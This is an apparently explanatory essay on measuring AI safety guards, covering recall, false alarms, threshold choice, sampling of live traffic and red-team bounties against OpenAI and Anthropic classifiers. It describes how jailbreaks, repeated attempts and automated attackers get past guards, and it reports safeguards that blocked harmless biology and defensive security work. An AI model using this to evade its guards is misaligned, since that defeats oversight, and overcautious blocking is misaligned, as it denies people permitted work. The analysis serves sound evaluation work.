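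When failures are rare, chance can also explain differences between guards. Cunningham and colleagues found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 red-team queries against the older pair of classifiers and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, less than half the rate. But if both systems were equally weak, the newer one would still do at least this well about a quarter of the time. The denominators also include every query a red-teamer sent while developing an attack, so these rates aren't miss rates.

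Nor is a miss rate per request the same as an attacker's chance of success, since someone who fails can usually try again.

### When guards work together

As in the first section's example of a probe and a stronger classifier, the overall recall of a two-stage guard is

*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂

where *r*₁ is the first stage's recall and *r*₂ is the second stage's recall on the harmful cases that the first sends on. For Anthropic's agent guard, the first stage caught 93.4% of the real cases of overstepping and the whole system caught 83%. The second stage must therefore have caught about 89% of what it received. On the synthetic cases, the same calculation gives 96%. The second stage was responsible for most of the misses in both tests, so a more sensitive first stage alone would not have helped much.

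The formula fails if testers measure *r*₂ on the wrong cases. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported a recall of 96.0% for the classifier that picks out conversations about biology and 83.8% for the monitor that then judges them. Multiplying the two gives 80%, but this isn't the recall of the whole system, because OpenAI tested the classifier on telling biology from other subjects and the monitor on deliberately hard cases. It also carried both figures over from an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, because GPT-5 used the same guard models. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published the recall of the whole system, which is more useful.

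Guards can also work side by side, so that a catch by either one is enough. If they fail independently, their combined miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates. For example, GPT-5.6's monitors scan both the user's prompt and the model's answer. In cybersecurity, they caught 74.9% of test cases at the prompt and 79.8% at the answer. If the two scans failed independently, together they would miss 0.251 × 0.202, or about 5% of cases.

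OpenAI reported that the two scans together missed 19.4%. If a case counted as caught whenever either scan flagged it, as the figures suggest, the prompt scan also missed about 96% of the cases that got past the answer scan, so it added almost nothing. In biology, it caught about half of the cases the answer scan missed. A developer who adds a second guard should therefore test both on the same cases and count how many get past both, because that number can't be calculated from their separate miss rates.

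A good result for the whole system can also hide a broken part. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. One task asked for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous DNA orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every variant with production safeguards refused, but an early variant with the biological classifiers switched off rarely did. The model's own refusal training was therefore contributing very little, which an end-to-end test alone would not have revealed. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task.

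### Counting misses in live traffic

After release, the developer can study real traffic, but reviewers normally look only at conversations that a guard has flagged. They can use those to calculate precision but not recall, because they don't know how many harmful conversations the guard missed.

The imaginary guard from the first section, for instance, caught 90 harmful requests and missed ten, which were among the 98,911 requests it didn't flag. Reviewers who read every flagged request would find the 90 but learn nothing about the ten.

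The standard remedy is to also review a random sample of the unflagged requests. But misses are so rare here that a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. By the rule of three, a sample of that size with no misses shows only that fewer than 0.3% of the unflagged requests are harmful, which could still mean almost 300 misses. Recall could then be as low as 23% (90 out of 387), although it is actually 90%. Reviewers would have to read about 30,000 requests to expect to find three misses.

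A weighted sample makes better use of their time. Reviewers read more of the requests that seem likeliest to be misses, such as those that scored just below the threshold, and then correct for having done so. If a request had a probability *π* of entering the sample, each miss counts as 1/*π* misses:

estimated misses = Σ 1/*π*

For example, suppose eight of the ten misses are among the 1,000 unflagged requests with the highest scores. Reviewers read 500 of those and 500 of the other 97,911. They will probably find about four misses in the high-scoring group. Each counts as two because they read half the group, so they estimate eight misses in total, which is close to the true ten. This takes no more reading than the random sample, which would probably have found none.

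The estimate for the low-scoring group remains poor because reviewers will most likely find no misses there, and a single miss would count as 196. This gap is serious because that group contains the attacks that fooled the guard completely. Reviewers can partly close it by choosing cases based on a signal other than the guard's own score, such as a different classifier or an account's history. Every conversation still needs some chance of selection, since weighting cannot correct for cases that had none.

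OpenAI has used uniform sampling on a large scale for a related purpose, forecasting how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave. It took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the final answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy. When it checked the method on the previous model, the simulated and actual rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer problems.

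This forecast covered the model without its guards, but a developer could run a guard over the same sample to estimate the guard's recall. The main limit would be the rarity of harmful answers. At 8.6 per 100,000, a sample needs about 1.2 million answers to contain 100 harmful ones, and requests for help with a biological weapon are surely much rarer than harassment. Automatic labels are also a problem at these rates, because a labeller that wrongly marks one harmless answer in 10,000 produces more false positives than there are real violations. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

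Some traffic can't be sampled at all. OpenAI drew its sample only from users who let it use their data to improve its models. Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI keeps none of the model's answers. OpenAI still screens those answers for biological and chemical threats, but nobody can check later for the ones the screening missed.

A guard may also not run on some traffic. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where outside contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so reviewers could find harmful exchanges only by returning to the raw transcripts.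 This gap would not have changed a recall figure measured on ordinary users' traffic. A complete estimate has to multiply the guard's recall by the share of harmful traffic that passes through it.

### Recall against a stronger classifier

People can't read enough unflagged conversations, so a developer can have a more capable model read them. This model can be a prompted classifier, which is a general language model that follows written instructions about what to flag, without special training for the job. A strong prompted classifier is too slow and expensive to run on every conversation, but it can label a large sample for testing a cheaper guard.

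Anthropic used such labels in its self-assessment study of October 2026. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the guard under test caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the 78% includes the high-priority conversations, recall on the others must have been lower. If a quarter of the flagged conversations had been high priority, for instance, the guard would have caught about 73% of the rest. Most of the disagreements would then concern less serious cases, which is better than if most concerned serious ones.

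But this is recall against another classifier, so the guard's true recall could be higher or lower. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 100 conversations, of which 90 are harmful and ten are false alarms. If the guard catches 78 of the 90 and correctly ignores the ten false alarms, its recall against the stronger classifier is 78%, but its true recall on those conversations is 78 out of 90, or 87%.

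If the stronger classifier also missed 30 harmful conversations and the guard missed them too, the guard's true recall falls to 78 out of 120, or 65%. If the guard caught all 30, its true recall is 108 out of 120, or 90%. The comparison gives 78% in all of these cases.

The pessimistic case is more likely when the two classifiers are similar. If they come from the same family of models or follow the same written policy, a conversation disguised well enough to get past one will often get past the other, and neither count will include it. Human experts can reduce the uncertainty by labelling two samples, one of conversations the stronger classifier flagged and one of conversations it passed. The first shows how many of its flags are false alarms, and the second gives at least a rough limit on what it misses.

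Even without that check, the method is good for tracking change. If a guard's agreement with the same stronger classifier drops from 78% to 60% on similar traffic after an update, something has probably gone wrong.

### The published figures

The table lists figures for guards from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some figures cover a guard alone, while SecureBio's figures cover all the safeguards together, including the model's own refusals.

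| What was tested | Share caught or refused | Test cases | Source |
|---|---:|---|---|
| GPT-5, biology topic classifier | 96.0% | Conversations about biology and other subjects | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, biology reasoning monitor | 83.8% | Jailbreaks that beat an earlier version, and borderline cases | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6, biology monitors | 94.8% | Production, investigators' and synthetic cases | OpenAI |
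| GPT-5.6, cyber monitors | 80.6% | Production, investigators' and synthetic cases | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6, novel biological threats | 93.5% | Red-teamers' key prompts on six substitute tasks | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, biology | 66.2% | SecureBio's BioTIER test | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology | 82.9% | SecureBio's BioTIER test | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biology | 100% | SecureBio's screening-evasion task | SecureBio |
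| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers, chemistry | 95% | Automated jailbreak attempts | Sharma and colleagues |
| Claude, nuclear classifier | 94.8% | Synthetic prompts | Axios |
| Claude Fable 5, cyber guard | 99.3% | 410 ExploitBench runs | Anthropic |
| Guard in Anthropic's self-assessment study | 78% (94% of high-priority cases) | Conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged | Anthropic |

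Few of these numbers are comparable. The nuclear classifier and GPT-5.6's biology monitors both scored 94.8%, but the monitors' result is more impressive because OpenAI built their test set to be challenging, while the classifier's test prompts were derived from the same list as its training data.

The two biology results for GPT-5.6 show how much the measured rate depends on the test. OpenAI's monitors caught 94.8% of OpenAI's cases, but the model refused only 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. SecureBio's figure also counts refusals by the model itself, so it should have been the higher of the two if both tests had used the same cases. The gap is probably mainly due to SecureBio wanting refusals for some requests that OpenAI's policy allows. SecureBio noted that the remaining answers varied considerably in risk, so the result doesn't mean that a third of the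 requests produced dangerous help.

The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on BioTIER is more reliable because the same organisation ran the same test on both. The share of requests that got through fell by about half, from 33.8% for Sol to 17.1% for Astra. Astra also answered fewer of the benign requests (95.3%, compared with 99% for Sol), so some of the improvement may reflect a stricter setting.

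OpenAI released GPT-5.6 with cyber monitors that missed 19.4% of test cases, and it listed no pass mark beside that figure. It argues that individual misses are tolerable because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and the effort required grows exponentially if an attacker needs a new jailbreak for each one. If each step independently had a 19.4% chance of getting through, an attacker would complete five steps only about once in 3,600 tries. But if a jailbreak that works once works at every step, the chance of completing all five is still 19.4%. A developer can't tell from recall on separate cases which scenario is closer to the truth, so one that relies on this argument also needs to measure how often the guard misses whole attacks.

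## False alarms and where to set the threshold

A developer can always reduce a guard's misses by lowering its threshold. The guard then flags the harmful conversations that scored just below the old threshold, along with every harmless conversation in the same range. Because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones, a small gain in recall can produce many false alarms.

The table shows a hypothetical guard at three thresholds. The guard scores 10 million conversations, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are harmful.

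| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful conversations missed | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 30 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | 10,000 |
| Low | 97% | 1% | 3 | 100,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 20 more harmful conversations and adds 9,000 false alarms, or 450 per extra catch. Lowering it from middle to low catches only seven more and adds 90,000 false alarms, or nearly 13,000 per extra catch. The ratio rises because the higher thresholds already catch the blatant cases, and the remaining ones look much like ordinary conversations.

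### The expected-cost rule

Decision theory has a standard rule for choosing between such options. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the expected cost per conversation is

*C* = *Mb*(1 − *r*) + *F*(1 − *b*)*f*

and the best threshold is the one with the lowest *C*. Only the ratio of *M* to *F* affects the choice. If a miss does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, the three thresholds in the table cost the equivalent of 31,000, 20,000 and 103,000 false alarms, so the middle one is best. If a miss is as bad as 50,000 false alarms, the costs are about 1.5 million, 510,000 and 250,000, and the low threshold is best.

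By the same reasoning, the guard should block a single conversation if the probability of harm is above *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is how bad a false alarm is and *M* is how bad a miss is. When a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold is about 0.1%, which justifies a safety margin that blocks even a conversation that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

Nobody knows how bad a miss would be when the harm is a biological weapon. But a developer can still use the rule backwards, to work out how much worse than a false alarm its chosen threshold implies a miss is. A developer that picks the low threshold in the table is treating a miss as at least 13,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and people inside and outside the company can then argue about whether that is reasonable.

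A developer can reduce the harm from false alarms by giving a guard a fallback, and can then justify a lower threshold than for the same guard without one.

Developers can also set a limit on false alarms and look for the guard that misses least within it, which avoids having to estimate how much harm each error does. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers this way. They set each threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how well each one resisted attacks. Two systems calibrated this way had lower refusal rates on Anthropic's production traffic, 0.073% and 0.038%.

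A third approach combines both errors into one score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that averages a model's refusal rate on harmful requests with its compliance rate on harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. Such a score is useful for comparing models but would be a bad way to choose a threshold for live traffic, because it ignores the base rate of harmful requests. For example, moving from the middle to the low threshold in the table adds 90,000 false alarms, yet even an equally weighted average would improve, because recall rises by seven points and compliance falls by only 0.9.

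### One harmful conversation in 100,000

At the middle threshold, the guard catches 90 of the 100 harmful conversations and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 90 out of 10,090, or 0.9%. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 111,000 for half of its flags to be correct at the same recall.

Whether 0.9% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the guard only blocks the answer, it interrupts one harmless conversation in 1,000. Most people can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, and many developers would accept these interruptions to stop 90 attempts at serious harm.

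Human review is harder to sustain. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 840 hours to review all the flags, or more than nine hours for every harmful conversation they found. They would also see more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so they could easily start dismissing flags out of habit. A stronger classifier can filter the flags first. If it keeps 95% of the harmful conversations and clears 99% of the harmless ones, reviewers receive about 186 flags, 86 of them harmful, and finish in less than 16 hours.

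Banning accounts on a single flag would be indefensible, because if every conversation came from a different person, the developer would ban about 111 innocent users for each guilty one. Heavy users would be more likely to be banned by mistake, since someone with 100 harmless conversations has almost a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

Requiring two flags would cut that chance to about 0.5% if false alarms were independent, but they aren't. A toxicologist's conversations resemble each other, so a guard that wrongly flags one will probably wrongly flag others. Because repeated flags can result from a user's subject as well as their intentions, a person should read the conversations before the developer closes the account.

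Developers can also match the penalty to the strength of the evidence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes graduated penalties for people who try to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) through ChatGPT. OpenAI shows them a warning, removes the conversation and pauses their access for 24 hours. If they do it repeatedly, OpenAI can restrict them for longer, close their accounts or report them to the authorities.

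### How OpenAI chose its classifier for abuse images

OpenAI announced those warnings in November 2026, along with a classifier that detects CSAM in images. It also published a model card (OpenAI, 2026), a document that describes a model's training, performance and limits. The card covers offline and online evaluation, tests by outside partners and how OpenAI chose the version to launch. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write that makers of such classifiers had previously disclosed very little. They argue that organisations need this information to decide where to set thresholds and when to involve human reviewers.

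An offline evaluation uses a fixed set of labelled images. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the US hub for reporting child sexual abuse material, let OpenAI train and test the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. Because the testers know which images show abuse, they can measure recall (the share of abuse images the classifier catches) and see how it varies.

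Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed abusive images in the first group two and a half to four times as often. A lower threshold would catch more of those images but add false alarms across all groups, so improving the training data may be a better remedy. No other developer publishes comparable figures, so nobody can tell whether rival classifiers have the same problem.

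An offline test set can't show what share of flags will be correct in use, because its mix of abusive and innocent images is artificial. To estimate that share, OpenAI evaluated the classifier on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, and that a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse. These estimates are consistent, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

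Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive. The new tool would flag 520 and still find all 200, so false alarms would fall from 800 to 320. The comparison doesn't give the recall of either tool, because both may have missed the same abusive images.

Partners then tried the classifier on their own material. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, which measures precision at a strict threshold. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules for banning people. SafetyKit, a content-moderation company, measured recall of 90% on drawings and animations that sexualise children. These results show that the classifier works outside OpenAI's products, but a company with different traffic should expect different results.

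The online comparison is a strong reason to launch the new version, because it doesn't require an estimate of *M* or *F*. A classifier that catches as much as another with far fewer false alarms is better, however much harm each kind of error does. But this holds only for the average image, and the new version could match the old tool's total catches while catching less for some groups of children.

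OpenAI also limited the damage a false alarm can do. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations can use the classifier only if they have a way to review flagged content and report it to the National Center. ROOST makes a free tool for this purpose.

### Refusals and computing costs at Anthropic

A guard also uses computing power, and developers have sometimes accepted more computation or more false alarms to reduce the other. When Sharma and colleagues tested their 2025 classifiers on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

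Cunningham and colleagues considered both figures too high for comfortable use in a product. They compared four systems, the last being the two-stage guard with a probe that the first section illustrated with a student's question.

| System | Computing cost (older classifier pair = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
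| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Assuming the older pair still added about 23.7% to the model's computation, the final system adds less than 1%. Most of the saving comes from the first stage, which has to score all traffic. In the earlier two-stage system, that stage was a language model about a third the size of the second-stage classifier, and it passed on about 10% of exchanges. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of computation, that system used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The final system's first stage is a probe that takes almost no computation and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, so the total falls to roughly 0.055 units, which matches the eightfold reduction the researchers report.

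The paper's table shows the refusal rate falling by about a third, from 0.073% for the older pair to 0.050% for the final system. This is a fairer comparison than the paper's other one, between 0.05% and the 0.38% from 2025, because the 2025 figure counts conversations, which may each contain many queries, while the newer figure counts queries. The final system refused slightly more than the exchange classifier did, but used less than a fortieth of the compute.

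OpenAI has been willing to use more computing power for safety at launch. Its Safety Reasoner is a model that applies a written policy by reasoning about it, so OpenAI can change the policy without retraining a classifier. The company often starts a new product with strict policies and a lot of computing power for the Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computation.

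### Fable 5's wide safety margin

Anthropic also started with strict safeguards when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and conceded in its launch post that they were "stricter than would be ideal".

The safety margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all questions at launch, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company's tests had shown that Fable could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere, and legitimate research can look very similar to weapons work. To make a live vaccine, for instance, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Building a classifier that could draw finer distinctions would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

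In August Anthropic narrowed the margin. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Fable could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, as did some low-risk questions that remained inside the margin.

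An 85% fall could come from raising the classifier's threshold or from retraining it. Raising the threshold always risks missing some of what the classifier used to catch, as in the table at the start of this section. Retraining can produce a better classifier, with fewer false alarms at the same recall. Anthropic describes the August update mainly as the second kind of change, saying the classifier had become better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad purposes.

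### Evidence that recall held

Outsiders would need the recall of the old and new classifiers on the same harmful cases to confirm this. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no figure.

The fall in fallbacks doesn't show whether the guard still catches as many harmful conversations. In the base-rate example, the guard flags 10,090 conversations, of which 90 are harmful. If an update lost half of those 90 catches, halving the guard's recall, the number of flags would fall by only 0.4% and the headline figure would barely change.

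A developer that loosens a guard can look for new misses by running the old and new versions on the same traffic. Any new misses in that traffic will be among the conversations that the old version flagged and the new one allows, so experts could read a random sample of those. If they found nothing harmful in 3,000 conversations, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the newly allowed conversations were harmful. The developer would still need to attack the new version, since past traffic doesn't contain the attacks that people will design for it.

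Anthropic published more about Fable 5.1, which followed in September. The model kept Fable 5's biology safeguards, but Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was better at hacking. Anthropic also reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. That can happen even with a wider margin because Anthropic doesn't count blocks inside the margin as false positives.

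Part of the improvement came from Anthropic changing what it wanted to block. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which mostly helps defenders, but its guard still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. In effect, this policy treats a miss as more harmful for compiled programs than for source code. Such a change can remove false alarms without making the classifier more accurate.

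To measure recall, Anthropic tested the guard on harmful examples from every category the guard was meant to block. The guard "fully saturated" the test, meaning it scored essentially the maximum. This is better evidence than came with the biology update, but even a perfect score only puts an upper limit on the miss rate. That limit would be 1% if the test had 300 examples.

In a separate test on compiled programs, the safeguards on Claude Sonnet 5 missed some of the harmful cases, so the test was at least hard enough to expose a weaker guard. But Anthropic drew the cases from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out, so the test couldn't include harmful searches that the probes had missed.

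To measure false alarms, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model decide which sessions were purely defensive. Fable 5.1's guard blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, though more than Opus 5's. This result is more useful to customers than the claim about false positives because it counts every block on defensive work, including blocks Anthropic intended.

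### Users whom the average hides

The launch figure of less than 5% of sessions is an average, so the guard could still make the system almost unusable for some people. Suppose 4% of sessions come from biologists, and the guard triggers in all of those but in only 1% of the rest. It would then trigger in 4.96% of sessions overall.

Independent tests of Fable 5 found a similar concentration. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects the results.

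| Test | Share refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, published scores for Fable 5 both with fallback on and with each refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. Its overall score on the Vals Index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

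The lower science score applies to developers who use the main programming interface without setting up fallback. With fallback, Opus 4.8 supplied about two in five of the correct answers, and a student with a few science questions might not notice much difference. The difference is larger on harder work. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, but the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus. Some of that gap may come from the tasks themselves, since the diverted ones were more often scientific.

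A guard can flag more harmless requests on a particular subject than another guard with the same overall rate of false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues tuned a probe and two external classifiers to refuse the same 0.1% of ordinary conversations, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

The biology complaints at Fable's launch were about very basic questions. Silicon Canals pointed out that a model marketed for scientific research could not explain prions, a kind of misfolded protein, without switching to a weaker model. Users also reported that harmless requests had stopped some sessions mid-task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and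 Mythos 5*, described them as overeager and designed mainly to avoid misses.

People who defend computer systems had similar trouble. Anthropic later listed secure coding, patching known flaws and responding to incidents among the work that Fable 5.1 blocks less often. A false alarm can do a lot of harm here, because someone containing a break-in may not have time to rephrase a request or apply for special access. The single *F* in the expected-cost rule is an average over users who lose very different amounts from a false alarm.

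Anthropic replied that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that it would reduce false positives as fast as it could (*Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity*, 2026). Anthropic also offered approved biology researchers a version with fewer restrictions.

That is a good answer to a biologist who would otherwise have waited months for any access to Fable, since they could already use the fallback model. It is less convincing for someone whose long task stopped halfway, or who got results from two models without realising it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so even professional testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

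## Attacking the guard before release

A miss rate describes how a guard handles a fixed set of cases. An attacker whose request fails can reword it and try again, so a guard with a very low miss rate may still fail against a patient attacker. If each try gets past the guard with probability *m*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ

If a guard misses 0.5% of attacks, a single attempt almost always fails, but 200 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. A person could make 200 attempts in a day or two, and a program could make them in minutes.

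Real tries aren't independent, so an attacker may do better or worse than the formula predicts. If the guard always misses the same few wordings and always blocks the rest, repeating a blocked request achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from failures, however, can succeed much sooner. Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every try. The attacker then has an even chance of succeeding at least once within 37 tries, compared with 693 if the chance stays at 0.1%.

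Account bans limit the number of tries. If the guard has a miss rate of 0.5% and the developer closes an account after three blocked requests, each account has a 1.5% chance of success, so the attacker needs 67 accounts on average. If opening an account takes half an hour, a single answer takes more than 33 hours. Someone who needs 40 answers would need about 2,650 accounts. Bans do much less against people who can buy accounts in bulk, or who find a jailbreak that works every time and so never get blocked.

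A developer can also make the guard stricter for suspicious accounts. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a stricter refusal boundary for accounts it considers higher risk. Suppose the guard's miss rate for an account falls from 0.5% to 0.05% after three blocked requests. The chance that at least one of 200 tries succeeds then falls from 63% to about 11%, and a user flagged by mistake can still use their account.

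### Who does the attacking

Developers use four main kinds of test, often on the same guard.

| Test | Access | Time | Incentive | Usual definition of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid bounty | The guarded model, often with feedback on which answers counted | Days to months | Prizes, recently up to $35,000 | One technique that gets detailed answers to a whole list of questions |
| Expert contractors | A copy of the product, sometimes with the guard's labels and reasoning | From 20 hours to over a month | Usually a fee, whatever they find | Finishing set tasks, or getting forbidden answers to several examples |
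| Automated attackers | Many tries, often with the option of going back after a block | Up to hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours | None, since the program just maximises a score | Share of tasks the model completes |
| Government teams | The guarded model, sometimes with the exact policy wording | Days, or several rounds | A public mandate | Forbidden answers across a domain, then long tasks by an AI agent |

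A bounty attracts people with varied ideas, but they may leave if they think they can't win the prize. Contractors can stay longer and learn a developer's systems over several releases. Automated attackers can run continuously, but they try only the kinds of attack their designers gave them. Testers have much less time than real attackers, but inside information that real attackers lack partly makes up for this.

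### Anthropic's bounties on its weapons classifiers

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to a 2024 bounty on their prototype, and 183 actively took part. Participants had two months to find a single jailbreak that got the guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if a grading model found at least half as much harmful detail in it as in a typical answer from an unguarded model.

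None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five. The best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grader, so many of their answers were probably less useful than the scores suggest. The results also depended heavily on the choice of questions, since only four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest.

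The published figure of over 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate. The team estimated the total effort from usage logs and participants' own reports at 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. The programme paid out $95,000, or roughly $20 an hour, and a criminal group might have more to gain than that.

The prototype also refused far more ordinary requests than the later version, so the bounty's result doesn't apply to the later version.

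A seven-day public demo in February 2025 had a different result. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. If the demo had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

According to Anthropic's post, attacking the demo was easier than a real attack would be. Participants could get an answer graded immediately, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and fix the weaknesses those people found.

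Cunningham and colleagues ran similar bounties on four successive systems. For the last two, they raised the top prize to $35,000, added a bonus for especially detailed answers and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes. Participants made about 198,000 attempts on the final system, which combined a probe with a stronger classifier, over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one "high-risk vulnerability", meaning an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail. It took 30 hours to find, and nobody got answers to all eight questions.

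This was the lowest discovery rate among the four systems, but one discovery is too few to rank them. Even if the final system were no stronger than the one before it, participants would have found at most one vulnerability about half the time.

No one answered all eight questions in that earlier system's bounty either. But expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty participants' failure was therefore a poor guide to what more capable attackers could do.

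### The tests of Claude Fable 5

In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it expected the cyber guard to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This comes close to a release criterion because it specifies the attacker and the effort, but it leaves out what the attacker would have to achieve for the guard to fail.

Anthropic built the tests around realistic tasks such as writing ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that if an attacker failed, the likely reason was the safeguards rather than the model's lack of ability. It distinguished jailbreaks that work on one task from universal ones that unlock most or all cyber tasks.

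By June 5, the public bounty had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at around 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Two people found jailbreaks for single tasks, and both tasks were among the simpler ones with legitimate uses.

However, participants in this bounty attacked Claude Opus 4.8 behind a similar guard. It used the same classifier but needed a different probe, because a probe reads the activations of a particular model. A private bounty on Fable itself received only 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. If each submission took as long as an attempt in the public bounty, all 2,000 would represent about 20 hours of work. Participants also had no direct programming access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block.

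Anthropic tested its models with an automated attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without harmlessness training. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get the target model to finish a short cyber task, and it could rewind the conversation. It succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, but on only 5% against Fable 5. Because the attacker could keep trying, the 5% is closer to a real attacker's chance of success than an ordinary miss rate is. Anthropic didn't consider the 5% a significant weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and had harmless uses.

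The UK's AI Security Institute tested the final launch version. Within a few hours, its red-teamers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute warned that it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks, so these times shouldn't be used to compare Fable with other models. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

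Another outside partner, which Anthropic didn't name, reported that Fable answered none of its harmful single questions, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Compared with the institute's result, this suggests that the guard recognised familiar attacks well but was weaker against new ones.

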